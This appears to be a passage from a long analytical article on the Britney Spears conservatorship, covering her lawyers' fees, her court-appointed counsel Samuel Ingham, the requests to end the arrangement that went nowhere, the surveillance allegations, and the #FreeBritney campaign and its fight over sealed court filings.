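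After Spears asked the court to remove her father, one set of his lawyers billed the estate $890,000 for about four months' work, including media strategy for defending the conservatorship, according to the Las Vegas Sun. By August 2021, his litigation firm, Holland & Knight, was seeking $1,356,293 for work between October 2020 and June 2021. Rosengart and colleagues pointed out that $541,065.50 of this, or 40 per cent, was for "Media Matters". The two bills probably overlap, so adding them would count some work twice.

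Spears had earlier paid legal costs for Tri Star's owner too. In 2019, the law firm Sidley Austin sent a cease-and-desist letter to one of Taylor's critics on her behalf, then billed the estate $350,000 for work that included Taylor's legal action. Samuel Ingham, Spears's court-appointed lawyer, told the court that the payments were probably "an impermissible gift" to Taylor. Harder said the charge was proper because Taylor had needed the legal help only as a result of her work for the estate.

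A conservator who fights his own removal runs some financial risk. Rosengart and colleagues warned Jamie Spears that he might become liable for legal fees if he contested the petition, citing a 1996 appeal ruling, *Conservatorship of Lefkowitz*. But a judge would decide whether he was liable only afterwards, and until then he could expect the estate to pay. The parties were still arguing about these bills after the conservatorship ended.

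### How well the estate did

The conservators defended their pay against criticism mainly by saying that Spears had ended up richer. Wallet said the estate was "nearly out of fund and cash equivalents" in 2008, that its problems were "of epic proportions", and that it had since grown by $20 million. By 2021 it was worth about $60 million. Harder called that "a success by any standard".

Wallet's description of 2008 needs some care because Spears's liquid assets were in a trust that the conservators could not at first access. The conservatorship estate could therefore have been short of cash while she was still wealthy. Adam Streisand, the lawyer she tried to hire in February 2008, put her estate at $40 million and argued that Wallet lacked the expertise to manage it.

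Growth from $40 million to $60 million over ten years is about 4 per cent a year. In that time, the *Circus* tour and the residency alone grossed some $268 million. Most of that money went to venues, crews, managers and taxes, so Spears could not have saved it. A performer in trouble can also lose a fortune quickly, and the conservators prevented that. But the total doesn't show whether their fees were fair, or whether she would have done as well with an ordinary business manager she could dismiss.

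The court's approval is better evidence for the conservators than the size of the estate. When Goetz approved the payments for 2014, she explained that the estate involved active management of a "substantial career, business interests and assets", as well as numerous trusts and companies. She had seen the requests and found the work worth the money. But she relied on accounts that the conservators' side had prepared and admitted were incomplete. Spears could not hire her own lawyer to go through them, so any objection on her behalf had to come from Ingham.

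## 2008 to 2020: her court-appointed lawyer and the requests that went nowhere

In the first year of the conservatorship, three lawyers other than Samuel Ingham said that Britney Spears had hired them, but none of them got to represent her.

### Adam Streisand and the hospital interview

The lawyers handling Spears's custody case put her in touch with Adam Streisand, who specialised in disputes over large celebrity estates. According to MTV's *Britney Spears' 'Lawyer' Ejected From Courtroom After Judge Doesn't Recognize Him*, he spoke to her for 30 minutes on Saturday 2 February 2008 and again briefly on the Monday, the day of the second hearing. In 2021 he described their plan on the Pushkin Industries podcast *Deep Background*. He thought the judge was certain to impose some short-term protection, so Spears would not fight the conservatorship itself. She would ask for an independent professional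 in place of her father, and they would work on ending the arrangement later.

Streisand proposed that Northern Trust Bank and Spears's business manager, Howard Grossman, should run the estate. But Ingham had also visited Spears for 15 minutes on the Sunday. He told Goetz that Spears did not understand the proceedings and that "she lacks the capacity to retain counsel", 6abc reported. Streisand complained that Ingham had turned up at the hospital unannounced. MTV mistook Ingham for a court investigator, perhaps because he was giving evidence about his own client.

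Goetz told Streisand that she also had a report from the psychiatrist J. Edward Spar but would not show it to him. On the podcast, Streisand said he respected Spar, accepted his conclusion and agreed to step aside, although he "probably could have fought it". But MTV reported at the time that Streisand told Goetz, "I am her lawyer," and that Goetz disagreed and ejected him from the courtroom. He met Spears again on the Wednesday, after she left hospital. Access Hollywood reported that his firm then announced he would not represent Spears because court orders prevented her from choosing a lawyer.

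Goetz made this decision before she had a full evaluation, which was not due until 13 February. She must have relied on an earlier document from Spar and what Ingham had learned in 15 minutes. The Daily Beast's *Britney Spears Tried to Hire Her Own Lawyer Again in 2009* claims that a judge turned Streisand away using the medical report that Netflix's filmmakers obtained. That can't be right, because the article dates the report to March, a month after he lost his argument.

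### The circle

Spears needed a lawyer to challenge the finding that she could not hire one. The obvious person to do so was Ingham, her court-appointed lawyer, who had helped to establish that finding.

California law did not require this result. Streisand said that someone facing a conservatorship can choose her own lawyer unless she is unable to retain one, and that it is "not entirely clear" what this means before a court has ruled on her capacity. He thought Spears had shown sound judgement by taking his advice and focusing on her father's role. Goetz could have let him stay only to argue about her capacity.

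In *Disability Rights Organizations' Application for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief*, Brennan-Krohn, Mizner and colleagues (2021) later argued for the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups that a judge should override a conservatee's choice of lawyer only if the lawyer is clearly unqualified, is unwilling to act or has a significant conflict of interest. They pointed out that under the Probate Code, a court should appoint a lawyer only when the conservatee cannot retain one or does not plan to. A person who lacks capacity for some decisions may still be able to choose a lawyer.

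In March 2008, Goetz let Spears keep her entertainment lawyer, treating her as capable of making some decisions but not others. Spears could therefore have a lawyer she trusted handle her career, but not contest the conservatorship.

Streisand himself has defended Goetz's caution. He has said that she was new to the bench and to probate, did not know him, and had no way of knowing whether he was working for whoever was manipulating Spears. Such suspicion is sometimes correct. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *'Free Britney' Precedent in Play* reports that, after California changed its law in response to the Spears case, Streisand persuaded an appeal court that conflicted motives should bar the lawyers another conservatee had supposedly chosen. But Goetz's finding was about Spears rather than any particular lawyer, so it ruled out every lawyer she might have chosen.

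### Jon Eardley and John Anderson

Jon Eardley, who said Spears had hired him on 12 February 2008, tried to move the case to federal court. He argued in his filing that she had not had "the benefit of a single hearing" and could not meet a lawyer of her choosing in private, Access Hollywood reported. He also claimed that she could not drive, use the telephone or see her friends freely.

The federal judge, Philip Gutierrez, did not have to decide whether any of this was true. According to International Business Times' *Attorney in Britney Spears case vows to fight on*, he ruled that Eardley could not be Spears's lawyer because the state court had already appointed one, and sent the case back. Eardley had "acted improperly", in the words quoted by TMZ's *Fed Judge to Brit -- You're Outta Here!* (2008). TMZ estimated that the episode cost Spears about $40,000, since Gutierrez did not award the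 conservators' side its legal fees.

Eardley's connection to Spears was thin. The NZ Herald reported at the time that he claimed she had phoned him for help before she went into hospital in January, which would have been before the conservatorship existed. Even so, the ruling meant that a second court now treated Ingham's appointment as a reason to refuse to hear any other lawyer, including one who wanted to argue that the appointment was unlawful.

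The third attempt, in January 2009, was secret. Sam Lutfi, the former manager whom the family blamed for the 2008 crisis, planned it with Adnan Ghalib, a photographer Spears had dated. They asked Jenny Eliscu, a journalist who had profiled Spears for *Rolling Stone*, to take her a petition to replace Ingham with John Anderson, a probate and family lawyer. Eliscu says Spears signed it in a bathroom stall at a Beverly Hills hotel. According to the petition, Spears believed Ingham was "not advocating adequately on her behalf".

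Ingham gave a different account in a 28 January email to Jamie Spears's lawyers, writing that Britney Spears had told him about the attempt, was "fully satisfied" with him, and wanted him to "squash" it. Anderson withdrew the same day, writing, "I can say no more; will do no more." Days later, the court ruled that Britney Spears lacked the capacity to hire a lawyer and raised the possibility that someone had forged her signature.

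If Eliscu's account is accurate, the signature was not forged, but Spears may still have been under undue influence, because the organisers were the two men her parents considered most dangerous to her. The secrecy is weak evidence of manipulation, since Spears had already seen a court eject a lawyer who came forward openly. Or she may have wanted Anderson and then lost her nerve with Ingham. A judge who doubted the signature could have asked her about it in private.

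### Who chose Ingham and who paid him

Goetz's court chose Ingham. Slides from the Contra Costa County Bar Association tentatively date his appointment to 1 February 2008, the day of the petition. He was an established probate lawyer who also worked on the conservatorship cases of the radio presenter Casey Kasem and the media owner Sumner Redstone. Both men were old and ailing, while Spears was in her twenties and had a performing career.

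Los Angeles judges picked lawyers like Ingham from a list called the Probate Volunteer Panel, although the estate normally paid them. A court filing in the Spears case, *Petition to Terminate Joinder* (2021), accused the probate judges of favouring Ingham and a few others, and of keeping a "secret black list" of lawyers they would not appoint. This allegation is unproven. Even without a blacklist, a lawyer who relies on judges for future appointments has a reason to avoid actions that may well annoy them, such as repeatedly challenging a conservatorship they support.

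Ingham charged $475 an hour, a special rate for unusually demanding cases, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. The court capped his pay at $10,000 a week. He earned nearly $3 million from the case in all, including about $373,000 in 2019, which equals about 785 hours at his hourly rate, or 15 hours a week. His 2019 earnings were about 85 per cent of Spears's own living expenses that year, which Business Insider reported as $438,360.

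Streisand was more worried about who could object to the bills. Ingham had to ask the court to approve his fees, and the money came from an estate that Jamie Spears controlled. The conservator had little reason to examine Ingham's bills as long as Ingham kept telling the judge that the conservator was doing well, but Ingham could expect more questions if he attacked him. Ingham's work on the case would also end if the conservatorship did.

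These incentives do not prove that money influenced Ingham. In 2020 he challenged Jamie Spears's management of the estate, and the court let him hire litigation specialists, whose bills came to $237,761 for seven months. He negotiated a 5 per cent discount on those bills for Britney. The challenge reflects well on Ingham, but the court's willingness to fund it when he asked makes his conduct over the previous twelve years harder to explain.

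### Her wishes or her interests

California law was still unclear about whether a court-appointed lawyer should argue for what the client wants or for what is in her interests. Streisand said a lawyer should be "brutally honest" with a client and then do what she decides, even if the lawyer thinks it is against her interests.

Brennan-Krohn and colleagues noted that under the Probate Code, a court that wants to hear an argument for a person's best interests can appoint a guardian ad litem to make it. If a conservatee's own lawyer argues for her best interests too, she may have nobody in the courtroom arguing for what she wants. They added that California courts had recognised a conservatee's right to effective and independent counsel, and to complain to the judge if she was not getting it. For Spears, using that right would have meant complaining about Ingham without another lawyer to help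 her.

The transcript of a closed hearing in 2014 is the strongest evidence of how Ingham saw his job. He told Goetz that Spears had been "hostile, aggressive, and extremely threatening toward the conservatorship", especially when her boyfriend, David Lucado, was present. He complained that she swore, once in front of her sons. He said he found this "very troublesome" and had told her father's lawyers so that Jamie Spears could protect the boys.

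Ingham passed a report of swearing to the side whose control his client wanted to end. Jamie Spears oversaw her visits with her sons, so the information could have hurt her. A lawyer sometimes has to act if a child is in danger, but Ingham was describing only swearing. A client who learned that her lawyer had done this would have good reason not to confide in him.

Ingham also told Goetz that he and Spears had recently met for 90 minutes, "at least three times longer" than any previous session in his six years as her lawyer.

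### The closed hearing of 2014

At Spears's request, Ingham raised six points with the court that day, including her father's drinking, the custody of her children and ending the conservatorship. He called this her "shopping list" and told Goetz that Spears expected the court to "simply sweep it under the carpet".

Spears believed her father, a recovering alcoholic, was drinking again. The conservatorship's lawyers replied that he had voluntarily taken regular scheduled alcohol tests and never failed one. His own lawyer said he had also taken one random test but refused more because the request was inappropriate. According to the Las Vegas Sun, Goetz agreed: "Absolutely inappropriate. And who is she to be demanding that of anybody?"

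Goetz and Ingham agreed to suggest a preliminary hearing on whether there was reason to investigate Jamie Spears fully. Ingham said this would give him something to offer his client "that does not have me going out and subpoenaing her butler".

Goetz said she would consider the request to end the conservatorship if Spears established a healthy relationship with a therapist and produced a year of clean drug tests, but she did not promise to grant it even then.

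Neither condition appears in the Probate Code. Goetz might have answered that drug use and treatment bore on Spears's health, which was part of the test for a conservator of the person. That is reasonable as far as it goes. It is harder to see how a drug test related to her ability to read a contract. According to the NZ Herald, the request was specifically to end the conservatorship of the person, so Goetz could have granted it and left the conservators in charge of the money. (The Las Vegas Sun describes a request to end the whole arrangement.)

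Ingham did not file a petition to terminate, so Spears got only an informal answer from the judge, with no date for returning to the question. A petition would have required the court to hold a hearing, at which she could have demanded a jury and presented her own evidence. If she had lost, she could have appealed the ruling.

Spears also believed that the conservatorship prevented her from marrying. Under the Code it did not, and Goetz said she didn't recall making an order against it, "but you may not want to tell her that". Ingham replied, "Somehow that did not come up in the conversation." This may have been a joke, but the judge and Spears's only lawyer both realised that she had misunderstood a basic right, and they moved on.

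Goetz and the lawyers on both sides also raised the possibility that Lucado was behind Spears's discontent. Once a court has found someone susceptible to undue influence, it can explain almost any objection this way. Spears's objections were attributed to Lutfi in 2009 and to Lucado in 2014. Some of these suspicions may have been justified, but she would have struggled to make a complaint that nobody could attribute to a man close to her.

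Ingham said he had encouraged Spears to attend the hearing and that she had chosen not to. That counts in his favour, since a judge may find it harder to dismiss someone who is present.

### The investigator's report of 2016

Two years later, Spears told the court's investigator that she wanted the conservatorship to end as soon as possible. The investigator wrote that it had become "an oppressive and controlling tool against her" and had "too much control". Spears added, "Too, too much!"

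She said she had security guards around her at all times and took drug tests several times a week. Her security team or an assistant held her credit card. She said she could not make friends without her father's approval, and that he had refused to let her re-stain her kitchen cabinets because of the cost. She pointed out that she earned the money and that everyone around her was on her payroll.

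The investigator also consulted the conservators and Spears's doctors, and concluded in a report that the conservatorship was still in her best interests because of her complex finances, her susceptibility to undue influence and "intermittent" drug issues. But the investigator called for "a pathway to independence and the eventual termination of the conservatorship".

The first two reasons were carried over from 2008 and concerned her money, but most of her complaints to the investigator were about her daily life. The third reason had more to do with her personal care, though an intermittent problem is a weak basis for letting someone else approve an adult's friends.

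Spears had clearly said what she wanted, and the investigator had written it down. The court should then have notified her lawyer, Ingham, to file a petition. It is unclear whether it did, but Ingham did not file one. This was probably the clearest missed chance of the period, because the law did not require the judge or the investigator to agree with Spears before she got a hearing.

The pathway to independence also brought no quick change. Three years later, Jamie Spears was still conservator of both her person and her estate.

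### May 2019

In the spring of 2019, a few months after she stopped working, Spears asked for a hearing so she could address the court herself. Ingham asked the judge, now Brenda Penny, to clear the courtroom because the discussion would cover Spears's finances and her children. Spears and her parents entered and left by side doors, TribLive reported.

Spears read a statement to the court. She said she had gone into a mental health facility against her will, on exaggerated grounds, and that she considered this a punishment for objecting to something at a rehearsal. She also said people had made her perform with a fever of 104 degrees Fahrenheit (40°C). She listed her recent tours and albums and said there was nothing wrong with her. Jamie Spears has denied wrongdoing throughout and says he acted in her best interests.

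A court can't accept such claims without evidence, but it can find out who arranged the admission, what the doctors wrote and whether she agreed to it. The hearing was closed, so the public learned about the statement only after somebody unsealed the transcript by mistake.

### A new conservator, but the same conservatorship

Jamie Spears gave up control of his daughter's personal life in September 2019, four months after her statement. He cited his health. Two weeks earlier, he had allegedly had a physical altercation with one of her sons, which led to a restraining order barring him from seeing the boys. Nobody filed charges. Jodi Montgomery, a professional conservator, replaced him as conservator of the person, and he kept control of the estate.

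Montgomery's appointment gave Spears roughly half of what Streisand had asked for more than eleven years earlier, in February 2008, when Spears wanted an independent professional instead of her father. Streisand had also meant the professional to be a step towards ending the conservatorship, but it continued for another two years with Montgomery in the role.

Montgomery's appointment was supposed to be temporary, and nearly two years later she was still "technically temporary", according to WHYY's *Britney Spears can hire own lawyer in conservatorship case*. Dividing the roles also gave each conservator someone else to blame. After Britney denounced the conservatorship in 2021, Montgomery accused Jamie Spears of adopting an "It wasn't me!" strategy after thirteen years in charge. The Christian Science Monitor's *With new lawyer, Britney Spears renews plea to end conservatorship* reported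 that Jamie's lawyer, Vivian Thoreen, found it odd that Britney would call her circumstances abusive and still accept Montgomery. Montgomery's lawyer replied that Britney's medical team had strongly recommended removing her father.

By 2020 Ingham had become much more combative. He opposed Jamie Spears's efforts to keep the case secret, and in November he asked Penny to suspend Spears's father from the estate immediately. "My client has informed me that she is afraid of her father," he told her, according to the Associated Press (2020). He said that Spears would not perform again while her father was in charge of her career. Her mother also supported his removal, and her mother's lawyer called the relationship between father and daughter "toxic".

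Penny declined to suspend Jamie Spears but said she would consider future petitions. She also approved a wealth management firm, Bessemer Trust, as his co-conservator. Ingham said he planned to file for suspension or removal, but by the following June he had not petitioned for permanent removal.

Penny could reasonably have wanted more evidence before suspending a conservator who had run the estate for twelve years. She suspended him the following September, saying that the arrangement "reflects a toxic environment", Fortune (2021) reported. Lynne Spears's lawyer had used the word "toxic" in front of Penny ten months earlier.

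Meanwhile, Spears's estate was paying for a new conservator for her personal life, another for her money and a more aggressive lawyer. Ingham campaigned publicly in 2020 over who should be conservator, but he still had not asked the court to end the conservatorship.

### The surveillance allegations

Any conservatee planning to challenge her conservator needs to talk to her lawyer without the conservator listening. In September 2021, Alex Vlasov, who had worked at the security firm Black Box for nine years, partly as its cybersecurity manager, alleged that Spears had been unable to do this.

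Vlasov told The New York Times that Jamie Spears and the firm had monitored Britney Spears's communications, including those with Ingham, and secretly recorded audio in her bedroom, capturing conversations with her boyfriend and children. He supported his account with emails, text messages and recordings, according to WorkFusion's (2024) summary of the newspaper's report.

A lawyer for Jamie Spears answered that his client had acted within the authority the court gave him, and with the knowledge and consent of Britney Spears, Ingham or the court. Black Box's lawyer said the firm had always behaved legally and ethically.

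Jamie Spears's answer does not rule out some monitoring, and a conservator of the person might have defended parts of it as protection. That defence does not cover messages between Britney Spears and Ingham. If Vlasov is right that those were monitored, her father could have learned of any plan to remove him before it reached the judge, and a better lawyer would not have prevented that.

### Why nobody filed a petition

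In early 2021, Thoreen told *People* magazine that Spears could ask her lawyer at any time to file a petition to end the conservatorship, and that she "has always had this right but in 13 years has never exercised it." That June, Spears told Penny, "I didn't know I could petition the conservatorship to be ended."

Thoreen was right that there had been no petition. On *Deep Background*, host Noah Feldman, a law professor, reasoned that an ethical lawyer would have filed one if Spears had asked him to, so she probably hadn't asked. Streisand called this a "sound chain of logic". But keeping her father out had mattered to Spears more than anything else in 2008, and it bothered Streisand that he did not hear of that objection again for twelve years after Ingham's appointment.

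Confidential records that The New York Times published in June 2021 showed that the conclusion was wrong. Spears had asked in 2014, through Ingham, with the conservatorship's lawyers in the room, and had asked the investigator again in 2016. Thoreen's statement was therefore accurate about the paperwork but misleading about what Spears wanted.

Spears plainly knew that she could ask for the conservatorship to end, so her statement is hard to accept in its broadest sense. Investigators were also supposed to find out at each review whether she wanted to petition, and a conservatorship handbook discussed in the ABA Journal lists asking the judge to end the conservatorship among a conservatee's rights. But she may well not have known that a petition would entitle her to a hearing. The judge had responded to her request with conditions and the investigator with a recommendation, so she could easily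 have concluded that release was a favor the court might grant one day.

Only those present know what Ingham told Spears. She said he had advised her not to tell others what the conservatorship had done to her. He did not respond to The New York Times's requests for comment, and his duty of confidentiality as her lawyer would limit what he could say. Sarah Wentz, a trusts and estates lawyer, said she "can't even fathom" why he had not filed.

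The best defence of Ingham is that he expected a petition to end the conservatorship to fail. Goetz had shown little sympathy in 2014, and the investigator had sided with the conservators in 2016. Even after Spears's 2021 speech won over much of the public, the family lawyer Peter Walzer doubted that a judge would release her. "My bet is no," he said in The Tribune's *Britney Spears' public support may not mean much in court*. A failed petition would have cost Spears a great deal in legal fees and might have strengthened the case against her.

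That would have been a good reason for Ingham to advise her against filing, but not to make the decision for her. If he did advise her against it, she should have known that a petition was possible.

Spears also had a reason to hesitate that would not have appeared in any court record, which was that the conservator she would have been challenging oversaw her visits with her sons. Her supporters claimed that people were threatening her access to the children to keep her quiet. Streisand cautioned that outsiders did not know what anyone had said to Spears, and that a relative who honestly believed a mother was a danger to her children might be right to warn her about custody.

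## 2009 to 2021: the #FreeBritney campaign and the sealed court file

The public did not know that Spears had asked in 2014 and again in 2016 for the conservatorship to end. Jamie Spears and the conservatorship's lawyers constantly asked for closed courtrooms and sealed filings. Judge Brenda Penny routinely agreed, according to *Britney Spears shows love for #FreeBritney in court filing* (Dalton, 2020).

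Fans who suspected that Spears was unhappy had to rely on her Instagram account, a few public court papers and rumour. Some of them campaigned for her release under the name #FreeBritney. They were right that she wanted to get out, though their reasons for believing it were often bad.

### What the public could see

Spears usually wrote her own Instagram posts and sent them to CrowdSurf, a social media company, which uploaded them. About ten people who managed her affairs met every Thursday to discuss the posts and other business. In rare cases, they withheld a post that raised legal questions. "She's not supposed to discuss the conservatorship," a team member told *The New Yorker*, in a passage quoted by The Mary Sue.

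Spears had occasionally mentioned the subject elsewhere. In an MTV documentary in November 2008, she said that even in jail "you know there's the time when you're gonna get out", but that her situation was "never ending". In 2016 she spoke about the conservatorship while recording a British chat show, but the broadcast left out her comments.

The press had some early clues too. Nieman Lab (2024) describes a story headlined "Britney furious as court keeps dad in control", apparently from the *National Enquirer*'s coverage in the summer of 2008. The story covered Jamie Spears's surveillance of his daughter and quoted her as saying, "You treat me like a prisoner." Serious reporters could have checked the story, even though they had good reason to distrust a tabloid. *Chasing Britney*, a study from the University of Wisconsin-Madison's Center for Journalism Ethics, argues that the press failed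 to cover the fight for control of a vast business, or to ask whether people could abuse conservatorship law for money.

*The New York Times* asked in May 2016 whether Spears still needed a conservator. Its article quoted a critic of the financial incentives but reported that Spears had regained significant freedoms and that the court and lawyers were protecting her from abuse. Reporters couldn't read the court investigator's report from that year, so readers got a much more reassuring picture than the judge did.

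### BreatheHeavy and the 2009 legal threat

Jordan Miller started BreatheHeavy, a Spears fan site, in 2004, while in high school. It eventually drew half a million visits a day, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Just that innocent, fan says*. He told the Arizona Daily Star that he coined the phrase "Free Britney" in posts to his readers in late 2008.

In March 2009, Miller announced that Jamie Spears's lawyers had given him until 3 p.m. that Friday to close the site or face an injunction. They accused him of copyright infringement. According to Complete Music Update's *Spears Senior orders fan site shutdown* (2009), the complaint concerned unauthorised photos, lyrics and videos. Access Online's *Is Britney Spears’ Camp Shutting Down Fan Site?* reported that many of the site's pages were gone by Saturday morning.

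The copyright complaint may well have been valid, since fan sites often post material they don't own. But Miller said the threat came only after he refused requests from Spears's father and her management "to stay quiet" (E! News, *Jamie Spears Squashes Britney Fansite*). He also said one of the lawyers, Brad Rose, told him, "Britney doesn't control her affairs."

Miller later told *The New Yorker* that Jamie Spears had phoned him and said "he was going to destroy my ass", according to Complete Music Update. Only Miller has described what was said, but the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported an angry call from Jamie Spears while Miller was still a student, so Miller did not invent the call years later.

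### The voicemail of April 2019

Tess Barker and Barbara Gray, both comedians, started the podcast *Britney's Gram* as a joke in which they took Spears's Instagram posts far too seriously. The Ruderman Family Foundation's *Saving Britney Spears with Tess Barker and Babs Gray* includes their description of how the podcast changed. Barker and Gray noticed that Spears arrived late to the lavish launch of her second Las Vegas residency in October 2018, walked off the stage without speaking and left by car. In January 2019 she cancelled the shows, citing her father's illness, and her Instagram account was then inactive for about three months.

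In early April, the press reported that Spears had just checked herself into a mental health facility. Barker and Gray said on the podcast that they doubted she had gone willingly or that she had gone that week. A man then left a three-minute message on their listener hotline, telling them they were "onto something". He said he had worked as a paralegal for a lawyer involved in the conservatorship and had left the firm about two weeks earlier. He admitted he had never had contact with Spears.

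The hosts said they spoke to him again, confirmed where he had worked and asked friends for legal advice. They did not publish his name. They released the episode in the middle of the night on 16 April, hoping it would spread too widely by morning for Spears's team to stop it.

A hoaxer could have taken part of the story from their previous episode, so the details he added are a better test. The best evidence for checking most of those details is Spears's June 2021 statement to Penny, part of which KQED published.

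| What the caller said | What came out later | Status |
|---|---|---|
| She entered the facility in mid-January | She described what she had been through in the four months before a hearing on 10 May 2019 | Supported, but the exact date is unknown |
| She did not choose to go | She told Penny this in 2019 and 2021 | Supported by her testimony |
| Her father stopped the Las Vegas show because she was not taking her medication | She said she had refused to do the show, and that she had taken her medication | Contradicted by Spears |
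| Her father said to blame his illness | A public statement said he had suffered a ruptured colon; she gave a different reason for cancelling | Open |
| Her stay had no end date | She left the facility around the time of the May hearing | Open |
| The conservatorship was supposed to end after the 2009 tour | The permanent order of 2008 had no end date | Open; a private promise is possible |

The evidence for the January date is the KTTZ (2021) transcript of Spears's statement. She could have included pressure at home before she entered the facility in those four months. She also told Penny that nurses had kept her from driving anywhere for a month.

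The caller may have been honest but wrong about the medication. Spears said her therapist had told her that her manager was accusing her of not taking it. If that is right, people around the conservatorship were repeating the accusation, and a paralegal could have heard it at work and believed it. Inside Edition's *Is Britney Spears Being Held Against Her Will* quoted the caller's account of the ultimatum as though he knew what Jamie Spears had said, but he didn't explain in the message how he knew.

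People involved in the case disagree about who sent Spears to the facility. She said her father approved everything and phoned to tell her she had to go. In 2019, unnamed sources told TMZ that she had wanted to go and that he had opposed it. In August 2021, Jamie Spears accused Jodi Montgomery and Samuel Ingham of having her admitted involuntarily. Montgomery's lawyer replied that neither had the power to do so, and that Spears's psychiatrist had made the decision. Jamie Spears's description of the stay as involuntary supports the caller's most important claim.

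Some of the numbers in Spears's account are unreliable. She told Penny that she gave "eight gallons of blood a week", several times what a human body holds. In a 2022 recording, she said six gallons, according to Woman & Home's *Britney Spears reveals she 'wanted to scream' in 'militant' treatment center*. She may have meant vials. The mistake is little reason to doubt her claim that she was in the treatment center against her will, which she had made to the judge while the events were recent.

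In 2022 Spears posted what she said were text messages to her mother from the facility, and complained that "there was no response". Complex reported that she also posted exchanges with a friend and with Ingham. The screenshots support her claim that she was looking for help, but they don't rule out that her mother responded in some other way.

### Fans who disbelieved her reassurances

On 23 April 2019, a week after the episode, Spears posted a video telling fans that all was well. She asked for privacy and wrote, "Don't believe everything you read and hear." Many campaigners thought somebody had made her say it.

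Two years later she told Penny that she had "lied and told the whole world I'm OK and I'm happy". Today reported that she also said she had been "in denial" when she posted that she was OK. Perhaps the posts were partly an attempt to convince herself, rather than just a script from her management.

The fans were right to doubt the reassurance, but they had no reliable way to recognise a sincere one. If they took a worried post as proof that she was in trouble and a cheerful post as proof that somebody was controlling her, nothing she wrote could have changed their minds. The court made a similar mistake with her objections, which it attributed to the men around her.

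Some fans extended this reasoning to far more elaborate theories. Dazed described claims that Spears was hiding coded messages in her posts, reading from something behind the camera, or not posting at all. The reporting on CrowdSurf supports the suspicion that others screened her account, but it also indicates that Spears normally wrote the posts, and it contains no evidence of coded messages.

Other fans noticed an entry in the 2012 accounts for a "consultation on dissolution of marriage" and concluded that Spears had secretly married Jason Trawick, her former fiancé and co-conservator. Trawick denied it, and lawyers offered ordinary explanations for the entry. Campaigners also circulated emails from 2007 criticising her father. Spears said Sam Lutfi had written them in her name, which he denied.

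The theory that Lou Taylor, Spears's business manager, masterminded the conservatorship is harder to dismiss, given her emails about it from January 2008. Scott Edelman, the lawyer for Taylor's firm, Tri Star, told the Los Angeles Times that the family had acted on legal advice, not Tri Star's. Tri Star was the firm campaigners distrusted most, but it too claimed that the sealed file would vindicate it. Edelman said "this nonsense will all end once and for all when records are unsealed".

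### Rallies, lawsuits and threats

The campaign began before the voicemail, which gave it a much larger audience. Another fan podcast, Eat Pray Britney, had released *Episode 1* (2019), titled "#FreeBritney", the day before. Supporters held their first rally outside West Hollywood City Hall on 22 April. They gathered again outside the courthouse on 10 May, while Spears told Penny about the facility in a closed hearing.

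Some fans thought Barker and Gray had acted irresponsibly and complained about the podcast to the FBI, the federal health department and the State Bar of California. Their concern was reasonable, because the hosts had broadcast an anonymous, second-hand account of Spears's psychiatric treatment. If the caller had been wrong that she was there against her will, the episode would have been a serious and unjustified invasion of her privacy.

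Jamie Spears sued Anthony Elia, who ran the site Absolute Britney, for defamation after Elia accused him of manipulating his daughter's Instagram page. He won an injunction in December 2019. Taylor sued another campaigner, Bryan Kuchar, who had used her name in web addresses accusing her of being behind the conservatorship. A defamation suit is a legitimate answer to a false accusation, but Britney Spears's estate also paid for some of Taylor's legal work that year against critics who wanted to free Britney.

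The campaign grew rapidly on TikTok in July 2020, after one of Spears's own videos set off speculation about her welfare. Ten days later, Andrew Gallery, a photographer who had worked with her in 2008, posted videos about a letter he said she had written in the third person. According to the letter, she had been "lied to and set up". Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, including one asking the White House for a congressional investigation. Neither the president nor Congress could simply end a California conservatorship, but the signatures gave politicians a reason to take an interest.

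Some supporters made threats. Taylor resigned as business manager in August 2020 after receiving death threats. By July 2021, threats against Montgomery had become so frequent that she asked the court for extra security, at an estimated $50,000 a month. Jamie Spears objected to the cost, which his daughter's estate would presumably have paid. Ingham and members of the Spears family also received threats.

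### The dispute over secrecy in September 2020

In an interview with the *New York Post*'s gossip column that Dazed dates to 1 August 2020, Jamie Spears called the campaign "a joke" and its supporters "conspiracy theorists". FOX 9's *Britney Spears’ lawyer says she wants court battle over conservatorship made public* quotes him as saying, "It's up to the court of California to decide what's best for my daughter ..."

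A few weeks later, he asked Penny to seal papers about his plan to bring back Andrew Wallet as co-conservator. Ingham opposed the request. In a court filing, he described public scrutiny as "a reasonable and even predictable result of James' aggressive use of the sealing procedure". He wrote that Spears was "vehemently opposed" to keeping her legal struggle "hidden away in the closet as a family secret". PinkNews' *Britney Spears says she ‘welcomes’ Free Britney movement in dramatic court filing* (2020) dates the filing to 2 September, while Dalton dates it to the following day.

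Supporters of sealing argued that the court had to protect Spears's medical information, details about her children and her trade secrets. The first two are strong reasons. A conservatee hasn't chosen to have strangers examine her health in court, and her children have even less say. Spears also had more to fear from publicity than most people, since photographers had pursued her through the crisis that led to the conservatorship.

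But these reasons justify removing particular passages, not hiding an entire dispute about who should manage her money. Ingham said that the Wallet papers contained none of the three kinds of information, and neither did many of the other filings. The motion also gave the commercial reason that Spears hoped to continue "her productive career for a long time" and that disclosures "could have a long-term, deleterious impact".

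It also mattered that Jamie Spears was asking to keep Britney Spears's medical information secret over her objection, in a case about whether he was doing his job properly. A conservator in that position benefits personally from secrecy, even if he sincerely believes it protects the person under conservatorship.

According to Good Morning America, Ingham also argued that the court needed openness to earn public confidence in protective proceedings, and that the whole world was watching. Dalton called his objection unprecedented in the twelve years of the conservatorship. Ingham's position had changed considerably from sixteen months earlier, when he asked Penny to clear the courtroom before Spears spoke.

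According to the filing, Spears "welcomes and appreciates the informed support of her many fans". The word "informed" let her accept their help without endorsing their theories. The campaigners were demanding an end to the conservatorship, which she had not yet asked for publicly. Their demand happened to match what she had been asking for in private.

### *Framing Britney Spears*

*The New York Times* released its documentary *Framing Britney Spears* on FX and Hulu on 5 February 2021. Only 265,000 people watched the first FX broadcast, but the film became one of Hulu's most-watched original programmes of the year. It combined old footage of interviewers and photographers mistreating Spears with an account of the conservatorship, and featured #FreeBritney activists and Adam Streisand, the lawyer she had tried to hire in 2008.

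The filmmakers asked Spears for an interview but could not tell whether she had received the requests. She later wrote that she had watched only parts of the film, was "embarrassed by the light they put me in" and had "cried for two weeks". *The New York Times* released a sequel, *Controlling Britney Spears*, that September. Days later she complained online about a documentary that brought up the past, without naming it, according to *Britney Spears says 'a lot' of last documentary about conservatorship is untrue*.

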